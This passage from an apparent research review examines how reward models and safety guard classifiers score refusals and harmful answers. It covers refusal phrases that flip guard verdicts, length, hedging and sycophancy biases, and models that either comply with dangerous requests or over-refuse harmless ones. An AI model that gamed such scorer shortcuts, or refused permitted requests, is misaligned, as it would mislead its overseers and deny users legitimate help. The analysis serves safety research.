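WildGuard initially caught only about two thirds of these responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct detections. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" flipped 4.63% of the responses, "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.35%, and the same sentence with an apology in front flipped 37.72%. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none, so the guard was reacting to the refusal and not just to familiar words.

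The two guards least affected were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses, many of which offer an alternative, explain the danger or change the subject. This variety may have weakened the link between refusal phrases and safety, though the guards differ in other ways.

Preference data for reward models may well have a similar imbalance, because the chosen answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models, which favored refusal for almost any request, are consistent with this. But the flip rates above don't apply to reward models, because a guard judges one response at a time, while a reward model's scores matter only in comparison with each other. A developer would have to run the four-answer test on the reward model itself.

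### Length, tone and style

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several other shortcuts in five open reward models. Four were fairly recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on the DeBERTa network. Most of the tests used mathematics and general knowledge, where the right answer is known, and none focused on refusals.

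To test for length bias, they gave each reward model school mathematics problems with three answers: an incorrect one, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one. These averaged 184, 171 and 477 words respectively. A model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually preferred the correct answer when it was verbose, so it was mostly rewarding length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred the shorter incorrect answer to the verbose correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

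If the refusals in a safety test are shorter than the harmful instructions, a reward model that penalises length has an unfair advantage, and one that rewards length may look less safe than it is.

A tester has to hold answer quality fixed to measure how length affects a reward model's score, because longer answers in a benchmark may also be better. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.267 between length and score, but it was one of the models that penalised verbosity when correctness stayed the same.

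Tone also affects the score. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer contained this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the confident one. This preference is a problem for honesty, and it could also lower the score of a safe answer that expresses doubt about, say, a drug dose.

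They also tested whether a reward model would prefer an answer that agreed with a mistaken user. They kept only questions the model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The share of cases in which the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user ranged from 23.7% (Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model) to 63.3% (DeBERTa). For the Allen Institute's model, one of the newer ones, it was 58.3%.

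The last shortcut is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues tested ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each one, they calculated how much more predictable each of 4,800 answers was to that model than to a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward model's score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. These figures pool scores from different prompts, so arbitrary differences in score between prompts may have made them less accurate.

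A reward model's style preferences could affect its score on benchmarks where the safe and unsafe answers come from different sources. In RewardBench 2, for example, some of the unsafe answers came from models with weak safeguards. Those models may write in a recognisable way, so a reward model could separate the safe and unsafe answers by their style without judging the harm.

Developers can correct some of these biases without retraining the model. To correct the length bias, Fein and colleagues took the average activations for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the activations just before the scoring layer. This greatly reduced the bias, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. A similar correction worked for hedging. But when they tried it on the bias toward agreeing with the user, the models became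 less likely to agree with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. They argue that style is also too closely tied to content for such a simple fix.

### What a regression coefficient shows

The controls so far change one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead estimated the effects of many features at once from existing text. They used Anthropic's public set of 160,800 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a small OpenAssistant reward model, also based on DeBERTa, that had trained on those pairs. GPT-4-turbo labelled each text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the equation

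score = (constant for the pair) + β₁ × harmless + β₂ × helpful + … + error,

where each feature is 1 if the label applies and 0 if it doesn't. The constant absorbs whatever the two answers in a pair share, including the arbitrary offset for the prompt, so the coefficients reflect differences between answers to the same prompt.

The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09, meaning that answers labelled harmless scored 2.09 points higher on average than answers labelled harmful, with the other labelled features held equal. This is a sizeable gap given that the model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2, and under the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the harmless answer. An earlier version of the reward model, which had not trained on Anthropic's pairs, had a coefficient of −0.85, so training on the pairs evidently changed how the scores relate to harmlessness.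 The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 in the earlier version to 0.81 in the later one.

But a regression coefficient describes an association, so it doesn't prove that harm caused the difference in score. A scorer might add 2 points for a refusal phrase and ignore harm. If every answer labelled harmless contains the phrase and no harmful one does, a regression on harmlessness alone will give a coefficient of exactly 2. Adding refusal as a second feature won't help, because its labels are identical to those for harmlessness. When the labels overlap only partly, the regression can separate the two. Revel and colleagues did label refusals, and they dropped any feature that the others predicted too closely. But a regression can adjust only for features that have been labelled.

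The labels can also introduce error. If GPT-4-turbo tends to label polite answers harmless, the coefficient for harmlessness will include some of the effect of politeness. Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when a different language model assigned them.

The coefficient is also an average across all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the reward model penalises compliance more when a request is harmful. It comes from a minority of the data, since GPT-4-turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither answer in 73% of pairs. A pair whose answers have the same harmlessness label provides no direct evidence about the effect of harmlessness. The reward model had also been trained on these pairs, so the result may not hold for new ones.

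The reward model disagreed with the human label on 43% of the pairs before training on them and 26% afterward. Labeling errors probably explain some of the remaining disagreement. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it ranked incorrectly both times. The reward model ranked 8% of all pairs correctly before training but incorrectly afterward.

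After the regression, Revel and colleagues tested wording directly by having another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while preserving the meaning. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they tracked, only a change in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When the rewrite made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that a correct ranking became incorrect rose by 13%. This effect is small but consistent with a preference for positive text.

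### One-word answers

Christian and colleagues tested the ten reward models on one-token answers, which are too short for an apology, padding or formatting to influence the score. They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, roughly 128,000 or 256,000 words and word fragments. The main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and two variants replaced "greatest" with "best" or "worst".

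If the score measured only how well a word answers the question, words that scored well for "best" should generally score badly for "worst". The models only partly followed this pattern. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, which makes sense for fragments of computer code. But a few scored well on both, including the non-committal "depends" and the refusal-like "impossible", so the models can favor evasive answers even when the answer is a single word.

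The wording of the question also affected how finely the models distinguished between answers. When the question used "best", nine of the ten models distinguished among positive words more sharply than among negative words. When it used "worst", the pattern reversed on average, but only five models individually showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking human raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. That would weaken safety training, which depends on telling a bad answer from a worse one.

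A comparison with human rankings gives this idea some support. Christian and colleagues used rankings from a website where volunteers had compared thousands of people, things and concepts in pairs. The reward models agreed weakly with the volunteers about the order of the top 100 items (rank correlation 0.19) and barely at all about the bottom 100 (0.08). The volunteers weren't a representative sample, so the difference between the two correlations is more informative than their size.

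More common words also tended to score higher, perhaps because of a bias inherited from the base model. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". A safe answer might therefore score lower because it uses less common words.

Two reward models from one developer's GRM series gave their lowest scores to very different tokens. These were mostly slurs and words for violence in the version based on Gemma 2, and mostly bits of malformed code in the version based on Llama 3.2. Christian and colleagues read the first pattern as a trace of harmlessness training and the second as a trace of helpfulness training. This explanation is a guess, and one-word answers are unlike most of the text reward models are trained on.

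### Rewording the prompt and the answers

In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether 26 reward models, including chat models used as judges, stayed consistent under ten kinds of edit. These edits were meant to preserve the task, unlike Ghazaryan and Dönmez's rewording, which changed what the model had to judge. Five edits changed the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five changed the answers by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding headings and lists, translating the text, or combining translation with extra length and formatting.

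For each preference pair, they used the margin to calculate the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer would win, before and after the edit. They divided the average drop in this probability by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. This measure can detect a shrinking margin even if the ranking stays the same.

On everyday chat prompts, edits to the answers did more damage than edits to the prompt. Translation caused a statistically significant drop in 22 of the 26 models, and synonyms in 20. Zang and colleagues write that 21 models failed on both prompt edits and answer edits, but their results table shows significant drops from both in 15 models, from answer edits alone in seven, and from neither in four. On either count, most models were sensitive to wording.

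The same audit found widespread drops on RM-Bench's safety prompts, both where the model should prefer a refusal and where it should prefer an answer. Drops were much rarer in mathematics and code. One model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, was very stable on code but fragile on safety, so developers can't assume that a model that is stable in other domains is also stable on safety.

A drop is sometimes justified, because a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence and an answer in another language may be less useful to the person who asked. A stable score also doesn't prove that the score follows harm. A scorer that ignored the prompt and counted apologies would give the same score under all five prompt edits. Teams therefore need to run rewording tests alongside the refusal-phrase controls, which would expose that scorer.

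Zang and colleagues also checked whether these drops mattered for training. They chose five reward models with small drops and five with large ones, and trained two policies with each, one on ordinary chat data and one on data with the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers. The larger the reward model's drop, the worse the policy trained on edited data did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor (−0.261, not statistically significant). This is a reason to record margins as well as wins when running any of the controls. However, the experiment covered only ten reward models and general conversation, and it did not measure whether the policies became less safe.

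## Reward models trained only on helpfulness

A helpfulness-only reward model is not trained on harmlessness labels. If it scores a refusal above instructions for a burglary, that preference could come from the base model, or from the helpfulness labels if people gave dangerous answers low ratings. But helpfulness labels may also teach the model to score refusals low.

In published results, small reward models trained on one public dataset almost always score the dangerous answer higher than the safe one, while two large models trained on a different dataset usually score the safe answer higher.

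### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova ran the most direct experiment. They used HH-RLHF, the public version of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, which has a helpful part and a harmless part. From each of six base models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters), they trained one reward model on the helpful part, one on the harmless part and one on both. They repeated this with three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models.

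The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the right answer, averaged over base models and seeds. Chance is 50% except on RewardBench 2, where it is 25%.

| Test | Right answer | Helpfulness-only | Harmlessness-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | Refuse | 0.22 | 95.78 | 41.56 |
| Refusals Offensive | Refuse | 18.67 | 99.00 | 87.00 |
| Do Not Answer | Refuse | 11.15 | 88.73 | 31.17 |
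| XSTest, harmful prompts | Refuse | 11.51 | 98.67 | 86.08 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | Answer | 91.36 | 5.76 | 63.91 |
| RM-Bench, harmful prompts | Refuse | 8.31 | 97.39 | 83.96 |
| RM-Bench, harmless prompts | Answer | 91.72 | 11.56 | 57.84 |
| RewardBench 2 safety | Decline | 11.09 | 69.68 | 33.41 |

Refusals Dangerous has 100 pairs, so the 18 helpfulness-only models made 1,800 comparisons between them. They favoured the refusal in four.

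A score this far below chance means the models usually rate the compliant answer higher, but it doesn't show whether they reward harm itself or compliance of any kind. The harmless prompts help separate these explanations.

### Working through the XSTest figures

On XSTest's harmless prompts, the helpfulness-only models preferred the answer in 91.36% of pairs and the refusal in the other 8.64%. On the harmful prompts, they preferred the refusal in 11.51% of pairs, only about 3 percentage points more.

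| Reward models | Refusal wins, harmful prompts | Refusal wins, harmless prompts | Difference | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness-only | 11.51 | 8.64 | 2.87 | 51.4 |
| Harmlessness-only | 98.67 | 94.24 | 4.43 | 52.2 |
| Mixed | 86.08 | 36.09 | 49.99 | 75.0 |

The average accuracy is always 50 plus half the difference, so the last two columns give the same information. The helpfulness-only models score compliance above refusal whether or not the request is harmful, and the harmlessness-only models score refusal higher in both cases. Only the mixed models distinguish harmful from harmless requests to a useful degree, and they still score refusal higher for more than a third of the harmless ones.

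The same calculation on RM-Bench gives averages of 50.0, 54.5 and 70.9. This is only weak confirmation, since the two tests share prompts.

These averages weight both percentages equally. Pooling RewardBench's 250 harmless and 154 harmful XSTest pairs would change the scores to 61% for the helpfulness-only models and 41% for the harmlessness-only models, only because the test has more harmless prompts.

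Accuracies ignore the size of the margins, so a helpfulness-only model could still have some harm sensitivity, like the invented Model A above.

Other results from the experiment suggest what the models learned to reward. Each pair in AlpacaEval Easy contains one answer from a strong language model and one from a weak model. The helpfulness-only models preferred the better answer in 87.39% of these pairs, and the harmlessness-only models did so in 17.83%. The adversarial parts of LLMBar, another test, include wrong answers that look helpful but don't do what the user asked. On one of these parts, the helpfulness-only models preferred the better answer in 23.47% of pairs, and the harmlessness-only models did so in 74.25%.

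Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to deceptive answers. This is hard to reconcile with the AlpacaEval result, where the same models picked the worse answer more than four times out of five. A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness-only models favour whichever answer looks more engaged and thorough, and the harmlessness-only models favour whichever looks less so. These preferences would produce all four figures even if the models encoded no information about harm.

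### Why mixed training can look like a failure

Tanwar and Atanasova report that mixed reward models frequently underperform single-objective ones. The same table supports both this finding and the XSTest averages, which seem to contradict it.

The harmlessness-only models beat the mixed model on the six safety tasks where the right response is to refuse, and the helpfulness-only models beat it on the two where the right response is to answer. Neither type does well on both kinds of task. To match the best score on every task, a developer would need to know in advance whether a request was harmful and choose the reward model accordingly, which is the judgement the reward model should be making.

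Averaging across the eight tasks doesn't solve the problem, because six of them reward refusal. A scorer that always preferred the refusal would average 75%, higher than the harmlessness-only models (71%), the mixed models (61%) and the helpfulness-only models (31%).

The same issue affects the paper's measure of "behavioural retention", which is the share of cases the mixed model gets right out of those that at least one specialist gets right. It averages 0.62 on the safety tasks. A specialist that nearly always refuses and one that nearly always complies will between them get almost every case right, so the mixed model is being compared with a nearly perfect score.

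Their claim still has some support. The mixed models fell below chance on Refusals Dangerous (41.56%) and Do Not Answer (31.17%), even though they had trained on the harmless part of the data. They also did worse on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons. For five of the six base models, the mixed version's validation accuracy was between 3.1 and 5.9 points below that of the weaker specialist. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest, the gap was only 0.6 points, so much of the cost of combining the two objectives may come from using very small models. (The specialists' accuracies come from their own parts of the data, so the comparison is approximate.)

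### What the HH-RLHF labels teach

The dataset explains much of this. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF and found that its helpful and harmless parts have very little in common. The helpful part, about 73% of the data, covers subjects such as cooking, history and holidays. The harmless part covers subjects such as digital piracy and alcohol, and its most distinctive words are slurs and terms for crimes. When they automatically sorted the conversations by topic, the two parts shared only general talk between a person and an assistant.

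A reward model trained only on the helpful part of the data gets few examples of requests that an assistant should refuse. When an assistant declines to answer a question about oregano, the refusal is the worse answer, and the reward model learns to give refusals low scores. It has few examples from which to learn an exception for dangerous requests. The harmless part has the opposite gap, because crowdworkers wrote its prompts to provoke bad behaviour and the evasive answer is often the preferred one.

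Only the mixed models are trained on both patterns, so only they have to use the request to predict which answer is preferred. But they can do this by recognising the topic, since words about crime and words about food are enough to tell most of the two parts of the training data apart. XSTest's harmless prompts use alarming words innocently, which would mislead a model that relied on such words. That may be why the mixed models did so much worse on those prompts than on the harmful ones.

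The harmlessness labels are also poor. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant had failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense.
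- 43.7% were still harmful, and had won because the alternative was worse.

These are the auditors' judgements, and other readers might disagree, but there are few good refusals even on a generous reading. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to prefer evasive or failed responses to ones that engage with the request, which is consistent with how the harmlessness-only models behave. The mixed models' 75% may therefore also understate what mixed training can do with better labels.

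HH-RLHF is still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova count more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026 and at least 501 public reward models trained on it.

### Meta's two reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta tested each on both kinds of data. The results seem at first to show safety emerging from helpfulness training. The table shows each model's accuracy, with separate rows for pairs in which annotators had marked one answer as significantly better.

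| Test data | Helpfulness reward model | Safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's safety comparisons | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| The same, clearest pairs only | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Meta's helpfulness comparisons | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| The same, clearest pairs only | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons | 72.0 | 55.4 |

The helpfulness model came within two points of the safety model on Meta's safety data, while the safety model was much weaker on helpfulness. But Meta trained the helpfulness model on all its helpfulness data plus an equal amount drawn from its safety data and from open-source datasets. *Llama 2* doesn't give the exact share of safety comparisons, but there were enough to make this a mixed reward model in the sense used here. The results show that a mixed model can nearly match a specialist on safety, which agrees with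 the XSTest averages, but we can infer little from them about helpfulness-only training.

The gap between the two models was larger on the clearest pairs in the safety set, where the helpfulness model misjudged 10.1% and the safety model 5.7%. Their averages on the full set are close because both models did poorly on pairs that annotators found hard to separate.

Meta built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because of the same tension that Tanwar and Atanasova later studied. A single reward model has to pick the better answer and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones, and Meta suspected that combining these tasks interfered with training. Each model still benefited from some data of the other kind. Making helpfulness comparisons 10% of the safety model's data improved its accuracy most on pairs where both answers were safe.

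The same tests included SteamSHP-XL, an open reward model built to predict which of two answers people will find more helpful. It scored the less harmful answer higher in 43.8% of Meta's safety comparisons and 34.2% of Anthropic's, both below chance. This result is closer to a test of helpfulness training alone, and it is in the same direction as the results for the 54 small models.

### A helpfulness dataset with the opposite result

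The best evidence on the other side comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), in which NVIDIA released a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team trained reward models to predict these five ratings and combined the predictions into a single score. None of the ratings concerns safety, yet the reward models did very well on RewardBench's safety section.

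The table compares them with reward models that the same team trained from Llama 3 70B on other data. The first two rows average Tanwar and Atanasova's results, weighted by the number of pairs in each test, to put them on roughly the same scale.

| Base model | Preference data | RewardBench safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Six small models | HH-RLHF, helpful part | about 38 |
| Six small models | HH-RLHF, both parts | about 63 |
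| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer | 56.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open Assistant | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | HH-RLHF | 81.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | HelpSteer2 | 92.8 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | HelpSteer2 | 91.5 |

This reward model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or at least tracks something that usually accompanies that difference. Its score of 92.8 is too high to come from always preferring the refusal, which gives only about 66%. If every pair counts equally, the model made about 53 mistakes in 740 pairs. Even if all of them were on the 250 harmless prompts, it would still have ranked 79% of those pairs correctly.

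Wang and colleagues did not expect this result, and suggest that people may implicitly associate helpful answers with safe ones. That may be partly why, but it doesn't account for the score of 56.8 with HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with the same five ratings. The base model was the same, so the 36-point difference must come mainly from the data.

HelpSteer's prompts all came from business tasks such as summarising a document, and one person rated each answer. Most of HelpSteer2's prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users shared, at least three people rated each answer, and the team discarded about half of the annotations in quality checks. Any of these changes could have helped, and no published experiment separates their effects.

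HelpSteer2 may also contain more safety information than its five ratings suggest. Its guidelines required annotators to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The reward models never trained on those marks, but an annotator who considered an answer unsafe may well have given it a lower helpfulness rating. If so, the reward models learned about safety from the helpfulness ratings.

The team also chose the weights for the five ratings by searching for those that scored best on RewardBench, which somewhat inflates the results. The effect was probably small, since using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the Nemotron model's overall RewardBench score by only 1.0 point, though Wang and colleagues don't report the change for safety.

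### When users mark down a correct refusal

Helpfulness data can also make a reward model less safe, because users often complain when they are refused dangerous help. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *WildReward* when they trained reward models on real conversations, without preference pairs. They took chats from WildChat, a public collection, and treated each user's next message as a judgment of the assistant's previous answer. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted these messages by level of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit thanks. After discarding the neutral ones, they had about 186,000 labelled answers.

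Some of the complaints followed correct refusals. For example, if a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat unnoticed, the assistant declines, and the user calls the assistant useless, the label records the refusal as a bad answer. To fix such labels, Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to check whether complaints were about refusals that had been right. This step, called refusal validation, corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data.

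They then retrained their 4-billion-parameter reward model without this step. They also tried removing feedback mining, which finds extra positive examples among the neutral messages. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench's safety prompts. The last column shows how much more often refusals won when the request was harmful.

| Training data | Harmful prompts (refusal is right) | Harmless prompts (answering is right) | Difference in refusal wins |
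|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4 | 72.0 | 62.4 |
| No refusal validation | 28.5 | 97.0 | 25.5 |
| No feedback mining | 68.3 | 77.5 | 45.8 |
| Neither step | 39.7 | 95.5 | 35.2 |

Without refusal validation, accuracy fell by 62 points on the harmful prompts and rose by 25 on the harmless ones. The reward model had become much more likely to score compliance above refusal in general, and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

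One reason so few labels could matter so much is that training reacts most strongly to labels that contradict the model. In the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of a pair's gradient with respect to the margin is 1 − σ(m), where m is the current margin in favour of the chosen answer. The gradient is about 0.05 when the model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher and about 0.95, or 20 times as large, when it scores that answer 3 points lower. Peng and colleagues used a different loss, designed for ordered ratings of single answers, but confident errors dominate there too. The 572 answers may also be a large share of all the correct refusals in the data, in which case the model would have had few other examples to learn refusal from.

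Some of the swing may be due to chance, however. Feedback mining has no direct connection with refusals, yet removing it lowered the score on harmful prompts by 22 points. Removing both steps lowered it less than removing refusal validation alone. These erratic results suggest that small changes in the data easily shift the boundary between refusing and complying. Measuring the effect of any one step would require repeated runs.

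The reward model in the last row learned from user satisfaction with no correction for safety, which makes it close to helpfulness-only. It preferred compliance too often, but it still preferred refusals 35 points more often on harmful requests than on harmless ones. That difference was almost exactly zero for Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness-only models on the same benchmark. Some users may have been less satisfied with harmful answers, or the base model, Qwen3 4B, may have had something that GPT-2 and SmolLM2 lacked.

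### What a reward model inherits from its base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide the clearest evidence that reward models can keep preferences from their base models. They reused the one-word method from the group's earlier study of ten open reward models, but with 54 versions of the question and word lists from psychology. One list covers agency (individual goals and achievement), with words such as "success" and "freedom". Another covers communion (relationships with other people), with words such as "love" and "family".

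When scoring answers to a request for something good, reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Google's Gemma did. The pattern reversed when the request was for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model, because the ten reward models also had different training data. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, using the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each word as an answer. They found it in both the chat-tuned and the plain versions.

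They also compared the two language models by running the mathematics of RLHF backwards. The formula for the ideal policy says how a reward changes a starting policy into a new one. If both policies are known, the same formula gives the reward that would turn one into the other, which for each answer is

β × log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy),

plus a constant for the prompt. They weighted this ratio by the average of the two probabilities, so that fragments which neither model would ever write didn't dominate the ranking. With Gemma as the starting policy and Llama as the new one, the highest-scoring answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" was "Freedom". "Love" came second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark.

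Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but then stopped closing, and it remained after training on about 77,000 preference pairs. In their experiments, reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that didn't close the gap between either model and a third built on Qwen. Two public reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 pairs still showed a striking gap, though that group used a method designed to preserve more of the base model.

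These experiments don't measure safety, because they contain no harmful requests or refusals. A preference for "freedom" over "love" doesn't make a reward model more or less likely to favour burglary instructions. The study does make it plausible that a base model's tendency, whether towards refusing dangerous requests or complying with them, could survive preference training, especially when the data contain few such requests.

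Malik and colleagues' comparison of base models on RewardBench 2 is more relevant. The choice of base model clearly affected safety scores, but starting from a chat-tuned version raised them for Llama and lowered them for Qwen.

### Size and frontier models

Frontier developers train far larger models than SmolLM2, so it matters whether the failure of helpfulness-only training becomes less severe in larger models. Tanwar and Atanasova's results for the three SmolLM2 models give a first indication. The figures are averages of the two XSTest accuracies.

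| Base model | Helpfulness-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 50.1 | 67.9 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 50.2 | 78.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 54.2 | 83.1 |

The mixed models improved steadily with size, while the helpfulness-only models stayed at chance up to 360 million parameters and gained only four points at 1.7 billion. Larger models seem to make better use of safety labels, but in this range size does little to make up for not having them. Size might help more at 70 billion parameters, which would be consistent with NVIDIA's results, but it is not enough alone, since Llama 3 70B scored only 56.8 when trained on HelpSteer.

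No frontier developer appears to have published a comparable test of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, with harmful and harmless prompts scored separately. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model, which led the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024, comes closest, but its published safety score combines the two. A developer could fill much of the gap by training reward models of several sizes from one family on the same helpfulness data, with and without the complaints about correct refusals, and publishing each model's XSTest percentages for harmful and harmless prompts.

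## Looking for safety inside the reward model

A helpfulness-only reward model that scores burglary instructions above a refusal may have lost the base model's information about which requests are dangerous. Or it may still have that information but give it no weight in the score. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they also examine the model's activations.

A probe can show that a reward model's activations contain information about harm, and feature analysis shows which parts of the activations differ between chosen and rejected answers. To test whether the score depends on any of this, researchers have to intervene, either by switching parts of the network off (ablation) or by copying activations from one run into another (activation patching).

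### Probes

After processing a prompt and an answer, a typical reward model holds a list of a few thousand numbers, h, in its top layer. The scoring layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r = h · w.

A linear probe does the same with a different set of weights, u, and turns the result into a probability that the answer is harmful:

P(harmful) = σ(h · u + b).

The researcher freezes the reward model, trains only u and b on labelled examples, and measures accuracy on examples held back from training.

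The probe and the scoring layer use the same h, so a researcher can calculate how much the probe's direction, u, contributes to the score. If u has length 1, the contribution is (h · u)(u · w). Suppose h · u is 0.9 for burglary instructions and 0.1 for a refusal. If u · w is −2, the direction adds −1.8 to the instructions' score and −0.2 to the refusal's, a 1.6-point advantage for the refusal. If u · w is 0, the direction contributes nothing, and if it is +2, the instructions get the 1.6-point advantage. The probe is equally accurate in all three cases. This calculation covers only the top layer and one direction, but it takes almost no compute, and published probing results for reward models rarely include it.

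The most important control is to run the same probe on the base model. If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on the reward model and 89% on the base model, preference training added almost nothing to what the base model already encoded. Researchers should also report the accuracy of always guessing the larger class, and test the probe on topics absent from its training data. The refusal-phrase controls matter here too, because a probe can learn to detect apologies as easily as a reward model can.

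### Six probes for each reward model

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that probes reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness probe trains on 12,215 answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, then classifies 1,000 others as harmful or harmless. The other five probes use answers from HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset of helpfulness ratings.

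The table shows the harmlessness probe's accuracy for six open reward models. The last column gives the baseline that Huo and colleagues list for a language model of the same size and a similar family.

| Reward model | Harmlessness probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 80.4 (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) |
| QRM-Llama-3.1-8B-v2 | 86.5 | 80.4 (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 83.2 | 77.1 (Llama 3 8B Instruct) |
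| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 68.6 (Mistral 7B Instruct) |
| UltraRM-13B | 54.5 | 78.1 (Llama 2 13B Chat) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 68.7 (Gemma 2 2B) |

The paper is inconsistent about its five baselines. The table lists them under the names of ordinary language models, but the text describes them as "trained as reward models using preference data". The comparison shows what a probe could detect before preference training only if the baselines hadn't already been through it. In that case, a probe can already identify most harmful answers from the language model's activations, and preference training usually makes the task easier. Some baselines may also differ from the model that the reward model's developers started with.

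UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B have the same low score, which suggests that their probes learned nothing. In the probe's training data, 53% of the answers are harmless, so always guessing "harmless" would score about the same. RM-Gemma-2B scores 45.5% on a harder version of the task with three levels of harm. That is 100 minus 54.5, which is also what a probe would get by putting every answer in a single class.

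The complexity task shows why class balance matters even when accuracy is high. Five of the reward models in the main results score exactly 90.9% on it. In its training data, 87% of the answers belong to one class, so the probes on these models are probably also giving nearly every answer the same label.

UltraRM's result is relevant to helpfulness-only training because Lambert and colleagues attributed the model's strong preference for answering to a focus on helpfulness. If the probe's result is correct, such training can remove information about harm from the top layer, which is worse than leaving it there unused. However, the probe may have been too weak to find that information. Huo and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass in batches of 128, only about 95 updates, at low learning rates. A probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing, and its success would also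 be weak evidence that the score uses the information. Training the probes for longer and probing lower layers would help determine whether UltraRM lacks information about harm.

Huo and colleagues also try to identify which qualities a reward model relies on for a particular score. They group the activations for labelled answers into clusters, such as harmful and harmless, and measure how close a new answer's activations are to the centre of each cluster. An answer to "How to make a pipe bomb?" falls close to the harmlessness clusters, which they take to mean that its reward relies more on harmlessness. But the distance shows only that the answer's activations resemble those in the cluster, and the scoring layer could still give no weight to the features they share.

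### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

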